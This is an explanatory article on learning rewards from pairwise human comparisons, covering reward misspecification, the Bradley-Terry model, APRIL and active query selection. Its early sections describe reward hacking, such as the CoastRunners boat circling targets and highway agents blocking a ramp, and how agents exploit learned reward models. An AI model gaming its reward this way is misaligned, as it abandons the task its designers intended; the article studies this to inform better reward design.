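# Learning rewards from pairwise comparisons as a remedy for misspecified rewards: how it was meant to work and what limits it

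## Why learn a reward from comparisons instead of writing it by hand

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, usually calculated by a formula that an engineer writes. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead looks at two pieces of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such answers to predict a reward for every step, and the agent trains on those predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two papers that appeared independently in 2011. The method later became a standard step in training large language models. Much of the evidence on whether it works comes from robots, simulated bodies and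 Atari video games, where researchers can often score the finished agent with a reward it was not trained on.

At each step the agent observes something (in an Atari game, the screen) and picks an action (a joystick move). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of observations and actions, and a clip is a short segment of a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy until its trajectories have the highest average total reward the algorithm can find, and this reward is the agent's only information about the task. Many algorithms discount later rewards, so that a point now counts for more than a point a minute from now.

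### When the written reward is wrong

Training therefore pushes the policy toward whatever the formula scores highly, and the formula may not match what its designers want. This mismatch is called reward misspecification. The true reward is the one that would correctly express what the designers want.

The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats, and most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed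 into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Reward hacking is the name for this kind of behaviour, which raises the reward the agent trains on while the true reward stagnates or falls.

DeepMind (2020) explains the boat as a case of reward shaping gone wrong. Designers often add small rewards along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the finish line may never reach it. These extra rewards are safe if the agent gains reward for moving to a better position and loses the same amount for moving back. A boat that completes a circle then gains nothing overall from them (ignoring discounting). The targets in CoastRunners gave reward on every lap and never subtracted any, so circling was the best available policy, and the agent correctly optimised a faulty reward.

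Engineers know about this danger and still have no systematic way around it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on self-driving agents. Eight teams behind that work described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. In effect, they were already judging behaviour by eye and then turning their judgments into a formula by hand. Having a language model write the reward helps only partly. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two such systems, Eureka and URDP, had written for 20 tasks with dexterous robot hands. Agents gamed 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, reaching high reward while failing the task. A larger share, 21.2% for Eureka and 12.6% for URDP, gave the agent nothing useful to learn from.

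More capable agents can do worse on the true objective when their reward is misspecified. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four replaced the right quantity with a related one, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, scored them on the true ones, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden, at some threshold of size.

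The traffic case shows what happens at such a threshold. An agent controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes and the flawed one for higher average speed, two goals that seem equivalent. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars a little, but those with large networks stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were already on the highway than on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute, because some passengers never got off the ramp.

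Besides larger networks, Pan and colleagues tested three other increases in capability, each in one environment: longer training, finer control of the actions and better observations. All three tended to lower the true reward, though the loss from better observations was slight. Some of the nine cases are weaker evidence than the highway case. In the insulin task, the flawed reward tracked the patient's health risk, while the "true" reward measured the cost of treatment to a patient short of money. Larger networks lowered the risk but spent more on insulin than the avoided hospital visits would have cost. Whether that counts as misbehaviour depends on who pays for the treatment. In one version of Riverraid, where the plane was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, more capable agents did better on both the flawed and the true reward.

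The most worrying result for a designer is that reward hacking occurred even when the flawed and true rewards were strongly positively correlated. The researchers checked this afterwards by computing the correlation over 30 trajectories for each policy they examined. It was strongly positive in most cases, and negative only for the highway task with average speed. A designer who finds that a formula agrees with good judgement on ordinary behaviour has therefore learned rather little about how well it will work once a capable agent tries to maximise it.

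### Demonstrations and scores

If people cannot write the reward, they might show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies a person's actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward that would explain those actions and then trains on that reward. Demonstrations would probably have been enough for the boat race, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course. OpenAI listed them among the possible remedies.

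Learning from demonstrations, however, requires a person who can do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours, which are hard to steer by hand. Many people who couldn't make a one-legged robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this to a sports coach who helps athletes improve without being able to match their performance.

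Kaufmann and colleagues raise further objections to learning from demonstrations. Many different rewards can explain the same actions, so demonstrations do not settle what the reward is. Agents trained on them struggle to outperform the demonstrator. People also often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, somebody who drives aggressively may well prefer a self-driving car that is cautious.

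The other obvious alternative is to have a person assign the rewards. Scoring every action is impractical because these agents learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, by Christiano and colleagues' estimate. It is feasible to score a sample of clips, say from 1 to 10, and fit a reward model to the scores, but the scores drift. A rater who sees one clip at a time has no fixed standard and tends to grade relative to how the agent is currently behaving, so a 7 in the first hour and a 7 in the fourth may describe very different walks. A rater who sees two clips side by side can judge each against the other. Christiano and colleagues say they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent in them than in scores, especially with simulated robots.

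They also ran a test that removed human inconsistency. A program supplied the exact true reward of each clip, and the reward model had to predict that number instead of the outcome of a comparison. On the simulated robots, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the numbers were hard to fit. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, mention researchers who use numerical scores instead because they believe a choice between two options can't express everything a person has to say about a piece of behaviour.

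### From answers to a reward

A comparison says only that clip A is better than clip B. To get from there to a number for each step, nearly all of this work relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts over the steps of clip A, and R(B) likewise. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person prefers A with probability

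P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The odds that A is preferred to B depend only on the difference R(A) − R(B), and each extra point of difference multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the formula gives exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 7.39 / 10.11. The predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is therefore about 73%.

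The person then answers, and training corrects the reward model by means of the cross-entropy loss, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. If the person agrees and picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks the second, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Over a whole set of answers the loss is

loss = − Σ ( μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A) )

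where μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. For a tie both μ(A) and μ(B) are one half.

| Lead of the first clip | Chance of preferring it | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

A confident prediction is penalized heavily when it is wrong, but when it is right it scores only slightly better than a moderately confident one. Confident wrong predictions also get larger corrections than confident right ones. In the example, an answer that disagrees with the prediction pushes the lead down with a force of 0.73, and one that agrees pushes it up with a force of 0.27.

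Training on a comparison pushes the predicted reward of every step in a clip equally, because the formula contains only the sum of those rewards. If a robot stumbles in the last half-second of an otherwise good clip and the clip loses the comparison, that result alone does not show that the stumble was to blame. The reward model can learn this only from other comparisons, in which stumbles and good steps appear in different combinations.

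### What comparisons cannot settle

Adding 10 to the predicted reward of every step in two 25-step clips raises their sums from 2 and 1 to 252 and 251. The difference is still 1, so the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is still 73%. In the formula, the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by exp(250), which cancels. Researchers therefore can't detect the added constant from comparisons of clips of equal length. If one clip had 25 steps and the other 20, the extra 10 per step would change the difference by 50, which would change the prediction. In practice the clips nearly always have the same length, so researchers choose the constant themselves. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that their average was zero.

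The constant is harmless if every attempt at the task lasts equally long, but it matters a lot if an attempt can end early. A positive constant then rewards the agent for staying in the game whatever it does there, and a negative one rewards it for leaving, as with the agents Kaufmann and colleagues mention, which quit a game prematurely to avoid negative rewards. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues removed all endings that depended on the agent's behaviour because an ending reveals information about the task, but the change also made the constant irrelevant.

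The scale of the reward, however, affects how often the person is expected to pick the weaker clip. Doubling every reward turns the sums of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2. The same clip is still better, but the predicted probability that the person chooses it rises from 73% to 88%. If someone who saw such pairs many times chose the better clip 73% of the time, the sums must differ by 1, whereas a rate of 88% means they differ by 2. If the person always chose the better clip, the choices would not determine the scale, since every positive multiple of the reward puts the clips in the same order.

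Noisy answers can reveal more about a reward than error-free ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Unlimited answers with Bradley–Terry noise, over clips of any length, determine the reward for every step that can occur. Error-free answers determine it at best up to a positive multiple, and in some environments they leave considerably more open. The difference can affect the policy when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a person ranks a fast finish above a slow one and a slow one above a crash. To choose between a certain slow finish and an even chance of a fast finish or a crash, an agent needs to know how much better each outcome is than the next, as well as their order.

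Both results assume unlimited data and a person whose errors follow the formula exactly, but real people don't err that way. If a few hundred answers happen to be consistent, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, so they grow without limit unless training includes a penalty on large network weights or a rule that rescales the output. Christiano and colleagues used both. The reward for a situation that appeared in no clip depends entirely on how the neural network generalises from the clips people saw.

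### One bit at a time

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards and one is correct. Nine choices can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 candidates and ten can distinguish 1,024, so identifying the correct one takes at least 10 comparisons, no matter which clips are compared. Ten are enough only if each comparison splits the remaining candidates nearly in half. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates predict the same choice, the comparison gives slightly less than half a bit on average.

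*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows how much the choice of question matters. Ranking 100 objects by asking which of two comes first takes at least 525 comparisons if any order is possible. If the objects are points on a plane and a person ranks them by distance from an unknown favourite spot, the paper's counting formula leaves about 12 million possible orders, and the minimum drops to 24. With an algorithm that skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier answers, the average number of comparisons needed grows at the same rate as this minimum. If the pairs are picked at random instead, one has to ask about nearly all 4,950 of them to be reasonably sure of the ranking.

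These figures do not apply directly to clips of a robot, because the clips are not points on a plane and people contradict themselves. But they do explain why so much of the later research concerns which comparison to ask for next. A person's time is the scarce resource, and a vague question takes as much of it as a precise one.

### Three links

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step toward safe AI because it would remove the need for people to write goal functions. It argued that a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or a slightly wrong version of the goal, can lead to dangerous behaviour. There is good reason to expect comparisons to do better than a formula, since an engineer writing a formula has to foresee every way of exploiting it, while a person comparing clips can see what the agent is actually doing and object. A boat going round in circles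 is hard to anticipate but easy to mark down, and OpenAI had speculated in its account of CoastRunners that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented it.

Learning a reward from comparisons works only if the person's answers reflect what they want, the reward model captures those answers, and the policy that maximises the reward model does what the model was meant to reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's known failures in much the same way, into problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy.

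A good result on one link is little evidence of a good result on the next. OpenAI conceded from the start that its algorithm could be only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks right. A reward model can fit all of the evaluator's answers for the wrong reason. The last link is the least obvious. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is trained to compare trajectories, but the agent then uses it as a target to maximise. The agent's behaviour changes as it trains, and soon the model has to score behaviour unlike any it was fitted on, a difference known as distribution shift. The reward model then has the same problem as the formula for average highway speed. It agrees with the true reward on familiar behaviour, but a capable agent's search for higher reward can lead it to behaviour where the two differ.

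If the boat race's designers had used comparisons, training could still have gone wrong in three ways. First, a person who wants the boat to finish the race might see two-second clips and prefer one where it curves smoothly into a target to one where it moves slowly along the course. Second, the person might judge every clip correctly, but if the leading boats in those clips also hit the most targets, the reward model would learn to reward hitting targets. Third, the reward model might be right about every stretch of water in the clips but mistakenly give a high reward to a lagoon that appeared in none of them.

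## APRIL, 2012: learning from an expert who can only rank behaviours

A robot swarm is a large group of small, possibly unreliable robots that work together. Its designer can say what the group should do, such as explore a building, but can't write down a reward for each robot's part. Demonstrations don't help either, because nobody can take the place of one robot in a swarm, and usually nobody knows what that robot ought to do. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), compare the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony achieves a given task. They also consider simulators unpromising, since the computation needed for simulation grows faster than the number of robots, and real robots differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances. But an expert watching the robots can often tell which of two behaviours is better.

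Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two methods from 2011, one of them by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. A year later the same researchers published *APRIL* (2012), short for Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning. It keeps the structure of their earlier method but chooses more carefully which behaviours to show the expert.

### One new trajectory per answer

In each round, the robot runs a policy while the expert watches, and the expert then says whether the resulting trajectory is better than the best one so far. APRIL uses all the answers to date to estimate any trajectory's utility, which is how much the expert values it. It then uses the estimate to search for a new policy to demonstrate in the next round. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag point out in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013) that comparing each trajectory with the previous best halves the expert's work,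 because each answer requires watching only one new trajectory. The expert does have to remember the old one.

The 2011 experiments had already shown that learning a utility reduces the number of answers needed from the expert. In one of them, a simulated robot had to reach the far end of a maze using infrared sensors that see only 6 cm, so all places away from the walls looked alike to it. A program stood in for the expert and preferred whichever trajectory came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. On average over 41 runs, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations, while a search that asked the expert about every candidate policy needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, learning a utility reduced the number of answers needed about tenfold.

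This took up the robot's time. In the maze, it tried 70 policies between demonstrations and showed the expert only the one that scored highest by the robot's own criterion.

### From sensor readings to a utility

The policies are neural networks. Learning the utility directly as a function of a network's weights works badly, because a small change in the weights can change the behaviour completely. For example, it may make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and end up in another part of the arena. In the maze, Akrour and colleagues found that a utility learned from the weights did not reduce the number of answers needed from the expert.

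APRIL instead describes a trajectory by what the robot sensed and did. At every step the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands. A record close to an earlier one counts as the same sensorimotor state, and any other record starts a new state. The trajectory's description is the share of time it spends in each state, so nobody has to define things like walls for the robot. When the robot discovers a new state, all earlier trajectories get a zero for it.

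Suppose a robot has only three such states, which a person would describe as driving in the open, following a wall and pushing against a wall. A trajectory that spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its time in them becomes u = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The utility is linear, a weighted sum of these shares written w·u. With the weights w = (1, 0.5, −2), it is 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.55. A trajectory that spends more time pushing against the wall, with u = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), gets −0.35. Each weight acts as the reward for one step in that state, and the utility is the average reward per step. The vector u does not record the order of the states, so a robot that follows the wall and then drives in the open scores the same as one that does the reverse.

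To find the weights, APRIL uses a ranking support vector machine, a standard method for learning from rankings. It solves the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·(better trajectory) − w·(worse trajectory) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0, for every answer i.

Each answer adds a constraint that the preferred trajectory should lead by at least 1. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which it falls short, C sets how heavily the slack is penalised (100 in the APRIL experiments), and the first term keeps the weights small. In the example above, the first trajectory leads by 0.9, so the slack is 0.1 if the expert prefers it and 1.9 if the expert prefers the other. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this method does not assign a probability to a wrong answer.

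### Choosing what to show

The obvious policy to show next is the one with the highest estimated utility. But a state that no demonstration has visited has a weight of zero, so the estimate gives the robot no reason to go anywhere new. The 2011 method dealt with this by adding a bonus for unfamiliar states. APRIL considers all the weight vectors that agree with the answers so far and works out how good the expert's favourite is likely to be after the next comparison. For a new trajectory u, this is

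EUS(u) = average over w of max(w·u, w·u_best)

where u_best is the best trajectory so far. EUS stands for expected utility of selection, a criterion that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had studied for online recommendations.

For instance, suppose that two weight vectors remain, both equally likely, and that the best trajectory so far has a utility of 5 under either. A cautious candidate worth 5.5 under both has an EUS of 5.5. A risky candidate is worth 9 under one and 1 under the other. Its plain average is only 5, but the expert will keep the old trajectory if the new one turns out worse, so its EUS is (9 + 5)/2 = 7. APRIL would show the risky one, since a failed demonstration uses up only one ranking. APRIL learns the utility only as a means to a good policy, whereas the volume removal and information gain criteria of later robotics work are designed to learn the reward itself.

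With hundreds of sensorimotor states, computing this average exactly is hopeless, so Akrour and colleagues approximate it in two ways. A candidate splits the remaining weight vectors into those under which it beats the old best and those under which it doesn't. APRIL replaces each group's average with a single vector, which it finds by adding the imagined answer to the record and solving the support vector problem again. This gives w⁺ for "better" and w⁻ for "worse". It then estimates how probable each answer is by 1/F, where F is the smallest value the minimised expression can reach. An answer that fits badly with the earlier ones forces the weights or the slack to grow, which makes F large and the answer improbable. The criterion becomes

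w⁺·u / F(w⁺) + w⁻·u_best / F(w⁻)

averaged over trajectories of the candidate policy.

This shortcut gives up the theoretical guarantees of the original criterion. To measure the loss in practice, the researchers used it to search for the best of 1,000 random points under a hidden linear utility. It did about as well as an estimate based on 10,000 sampled weight vectors. As the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, however, the approximation got worse and its advantage over random selection began to shrink.

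### A car in a valley and a simulated patient

In both main experiments, a program again played the expert, and the results are averages over 101 runs. Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which received an expert's trajectory at the start.

In the mountain car task, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The simulated expert preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that came closer within 1,000 steps. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after 7 iterations on average, and APRIL caught up after about 15 rankings. The researchers suggest that the expert's trajectory was less useful than one might expect because it ends at the top, so the top never appears in the trajectory's description. The reward then has to be negative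 in every other state to make the car hurry.

The other task was to choose a monthly dose of chemotherapy, between 0 and 1, for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months. Apart from random noise and a risk of death, the model is

next tumour size = tumour size + 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

next toxicity = toxicity + 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

where the growth terms use the starting value of toxicity or tumour size if the current one is lower. The expert preferred the treatment with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. A higher dose takes exactly as much off the tumour as it adds to the toxicity, so the gain has to come from timing. A tumour that reaches zero does not grow back in this model. Working through the equations from the experiment's starting point, without noise, three months at full dose remove the tumour, and five months without treatment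 then bring the toxicity down to zero.

Inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy in its second iteration, probably because the expert's trajectory spends so much time in the state with no tumour and no toxicity that this state immediately gets the highest weight. APRIL again needed about 15 rankings. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not catch up in either task within the rounds tested.

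The 15 rankings and the 2 or 7 iterations measure different things, because extra iterations of inverse reinforcement learning require no work from the expert. But that method needs a good trajectory to start with, which the designer of a swarm can't supply. The rankings carry at most 15 bits of information in total, but a real expert would have had to watch a whole trajectory to give each one.

### Short clips and ranked actions

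Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), wanted to spare the expert these long trajectories. They show the expert two short clips that start from the same state, most of them 10 or 20 steps long, and ask which is closer to what a good policy would have done. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each answer, without learning a reward. In their model, the closer one clip is to the target behaviour than the other, the more likely the expert is to pick it, so errors are more common when the two clips are about equally close.

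On mountain car, 50 comparisons chosen to change this distribution as much as possible did as well as more than 500 random ones. Random pairs were often nearly identical and taught the learner little. The choice of comparison hardly mattered in two of the other three tasks. One of these was balancing a bicycle, where Wilson and colleagues had to start every clip close to balance because no policy can prevent a fall from most other positions. The method therefore needs someone who knows which starting states are worth asking about. The experiments also used an unusually easy expert, a program that answered according to the same formula the learner assumed. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the approach would extend to complex tasks or to real people.

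Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, expanded on the other of the two founding papers from 2011. They objected to falsely precise rewards, such as the −60 that an earlier study of cancer treatment had assigned to a patient's death. They preferred one treatment to another if the patient survived only under the first. If the patient survived under both, the preferred treatment had to be no worse on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. If each treatment was better on one measure, they left the two unranked. Their method used these comparisons to learn how to rank the possible doses for each state of the patient. Among 200 simulated patients, it led to fewer deaths than any fixed dose or random dosing.

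To compare two doses, the method simulates what happens after each one ten times. Four doses make six pairs, so each state takes 60 comparisons. A written rule can be used to make that many, but a doctor could not make them for a thousand patients. APRIL used the cancer model from this line of work, but its simulated expert added tumour size to toxicity, which brought back the fixed trade-off that Fürnkranz and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

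### When the expert makes mistakes

APRIL assumes that every answer is correct. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) concluded that this hardly holds with a real robot. The researchers used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to drive up to a second, stationary robot with its lights on. They acted as the experts and defined the robot's 16 states and 5 actions by hand. With a revised method that allows for errors, the robot learned the task in all five runs after about six answers. In one run, the expert's third answer was wrong. The state in which the robot sees nothing then got the highest weight, and the next policy performed poorly, but the method recovered one round later.

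A simulated grid of 25 squares, where moves failed half the time, was harder. After 60 answers, only three quarters of the runs had found the right behaviour. Akrour and colleagues blamed this on approximating the remaining weight vectors too coarsely.

The model of errors reappears in *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014). If the first trajectory leads by z in utility, the user prefers it with probability

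(δ + z) / 2δ

as long as z lies between −δ and δ, and beyond that range the user never errs. With δ = 2, a lead of 1 gives 75%, close to the 73% of the Bradley–Terry formula, but a lead of 2 gives certainty. The method doesn't need to know δ, since it averages over all values up to a chosen limit.

On average the method needed 2 answers to balance a pole on a cart, 15 to ride a bicycle and 30 to solve a 25-square grid. With Nao, a humanoid robot, it needed 10 answers to reach a target posture in a problem with 13 states and 24 in a problem with 20 states. The pole took so few answers largely because its trajectories were described by only nine features, one of them centred on the balanced position, and the method mainly had to learn that this feature mattered.

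In the same experiments, when the learner underestimated a simulated user's competence, it caused that user to make more mistakes. The learner gave the user's answers less weight and improved more slowly, so it kept showing poor trajectories that were hard to tell apart.

### Why so few answers were enough

Fifteen one-bit answers were enough in APRIL's experiments because the set-up had already excluded nearly every alternative. The policies for the car and the patient each took only two numbers as input. The utility was linear, so anything learned about a state from one trajectory applied to every other trajectory that visited it. The simulated expert's answers never contradicted each other. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same basic approach with neural reward models, note that the earlier work dealt with at most four degrees of freedom or small discrete problems. They also describe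 the earlier work's features as hand-coded, which is true of the later pole and e-puck experiments but not of APRIL, whose states were found automatically.

These experiments did not test the original problem. The closest they came to a swarm was the pair of simulated robots from 2011. The simulated experts in APRIL also followed rules simple enough to state in one sentence, and an engineer could have turned either rule into a reward. The experiments therefore show that a few rankings can recover a goal that somebody has already written down, but they are weaker evidence that rankings can convey a goal that nobody can write down.

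The experiments also provide little evidence about reward hacking, because the expert keeps ranking policies throughout learning. If APRIL's search finds a policy that the estimated utility overrates, the expert sees that policy next, and the expert's ranking corrects the estimate. None of the experiments trained a new agent on a finished utility without further rankings.

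## Simulated driving and the Fetch robot: choosing which comparison to ask for

APRIL used expected utility of selection to pick questions that would quickly lead to a good policy. A self-driving car needs to handle new traffic, and a reward can carry over because the car can use it to plan in any situation. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to learn the reward itself in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They noted that a learned reward depends heavily on the surroundings and trajectories seen in training, so in their method the robot constructs both for each question.

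### A weight for each feature

As in APRIL, the score of a trajectory is a weighted sum, but here an engineer chooses the quantities to be weighted, which are known as features:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … = w·φ(ξ)

where ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) lists its features and w lists the weights. A later version of the driving task has four features. They measure how well the car keeps to the middle of a lane, how far its speed departs from a set value, how closely it points along the road and how near it comes to another car. The comparisons determine only the four weights.

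The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible weight vectors. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule,

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w)

and takes p(answer | w) from the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose only two candidates for w remain, both equally likely. One describes a passenger who cares mostly about staying in the lane, the other a passenger who cares mostly about keeping away from other cars. In trajectory A the car stays in its lane and passes close to another car, and in trajectory B it swerves across the line to leave more room. Under the "lane" weights, A's reward is higher by 1, so the passenger would choose A with probability 73%. Under the "distance" weights, B's reward is higher by 2, and the probability of choosing A is 12%.

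The passenger chooses B. The robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of this answer under that candidate, which leaves 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.13 for "lane" and 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for "distance". Dividing each by their sum, 0.57, gives probabilities of 23% and 77%.

Volume removal, the criterion that Sadigh and colleagues used to choose questions, looks at the sum before that division. It started at 1 and fell to 0.57, so the answer removed a volume of 0.43. If the passenger had chosen A, the answer would have removed 0.57. The robot doesn't know which answer it will get, so it scores the question by the smaller of the two numbers and looks for the question with the highest score:

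maximise min( E[1 − p(A | w)], E[1 − p(B | w)] )

where E is the average over the current distribution of w. The search covers the starting positions, the other car's movements and two sequences of steering and acceleration for the robot's own car.

In a driving simulator, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not construct new trajectories to ask about. When Sadigh and colleagues then ran a user study, the learned rewards were similar from one person to the next. Driving is therefore a rather weak test of whether the method picks up personal preferences, since one sensible set of weights would have suited nearly everybody.

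### Ten questions at a time

The computer took an average of 79 seconds to construct each question in the driving simulator, and 189 seconds with a simulated swimming robot. Somebody answering 150 questions about driving would spend more than three hours waiting.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the wait by preparing ten questions at once. They drew 500,000 random pairs of trajectories beforehand, so the computer only had to score them. However, the ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near copies of one another, so once a person has answered one, the others add little information. Their best remedy, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two most alike, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain. The average wait for a driving question fell to 5.5 seconds, or about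 14 minutes for 150 questions. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that drawing the pool in advance somewhat favours batches in this comparison.

But the robot has to choose all ten questions before it gets any answers. On a simple linear test problem, the robot learned the most per answer when it chose one question at a time, less with successive elimination and least with random questions. But choosing one at a time did poorly with a simulated lunar lander and a robot that tosses a ball at baskets. The researchers suspect that its search through all possible trajectories had stopped at mediocre questions, a problem the fixed pool avoided. A later version of the work, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), selects each batch with a determinantal point process, a statistical tool for drawing sets whose members differ from one another. This method clearly outperformed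 both random questions and questions chosen one at a time when computing time was taken into account.

Ten people then answered 150 questions each about driving and another 150 about tossing. After about 70 answers, the learned reward produced safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. That is a lot of answers for four weights, although each batch method reportedly started with ten random questions. Eight of the ten people had ordinary driving preferences. Of the other two, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. In the second case, the method may have learned exactly what the answers implied, and the problem was that the person misread the clips.

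Several people in the tossing task were unsure how to judge a ball that fell between the baskets, and the weights learned from their answers remained uncertain. By contrast, in every simulation except the linear test problem, the simulated users knew the true weights and always answered correctly, even when two trajectories differed only slightly.

### The same trajectory twice

People can't see tiny differences between trajectories, but volume removal gives the robot no reason to avoid asking about them. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that an absurd query, showing the person the same trajectory twice, is optimal under this criterion.

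For the passenger above, the question about the lane and the swerve scored 0.43. If A and B are instead the same trajectory, the passenger will choose A with probability 50% under both candidates. Whatever the answer, the robot halves both candidates' probabilities to 0.25. Their sum falls from 1 to 0.5, so this question removes a volume of 0.5 and scores higher than the sensible one. But dividing by the sum returns each candidate to 50%, so the robot has learned nothing.

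No question can score higher, because under every candidate the chances of the two answers add up to 1. The volumes the two answers would remove therefore also add up to 1, so the smaller one is at most one half. The proof in *Asking Easy Questions* uses the average over the possible answers instead of the smaller value, and extends to questions with more than two options. With K identical trajectories, the score is 1 − 1/K, which is again the highest possible.

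Sadigh and colleagues had shown that a robot that always asks the highest-scoring question removes at least 90% as much volume as the best possible strategy would, provided it asks about 2.3 times as many questions. A robot that showed identical pairs forever would meet this guarantee. Volume removal had still worked well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding the highest-scoring question. The score has many local peaks, and the search usually stops at one of these, where the two trajectories differ and the answer is useful.

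### The robot's uncertainty minus the person's

They proposed choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain a person with weights w would be about their own answer. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person finds obvious.

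Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with two questions. For the first, A and B are equally likely under every candidate. For the second, A is certain under half the candidates and B is certain under the other half. The robot's overall prediction is 50/50 in both cases, and volume removal takes only that prediction into account. The table also includes the question about the lane and the swerve.

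| Question | Chance of choosing A under each half of the candidates | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate answers 50/50 | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clean split | 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
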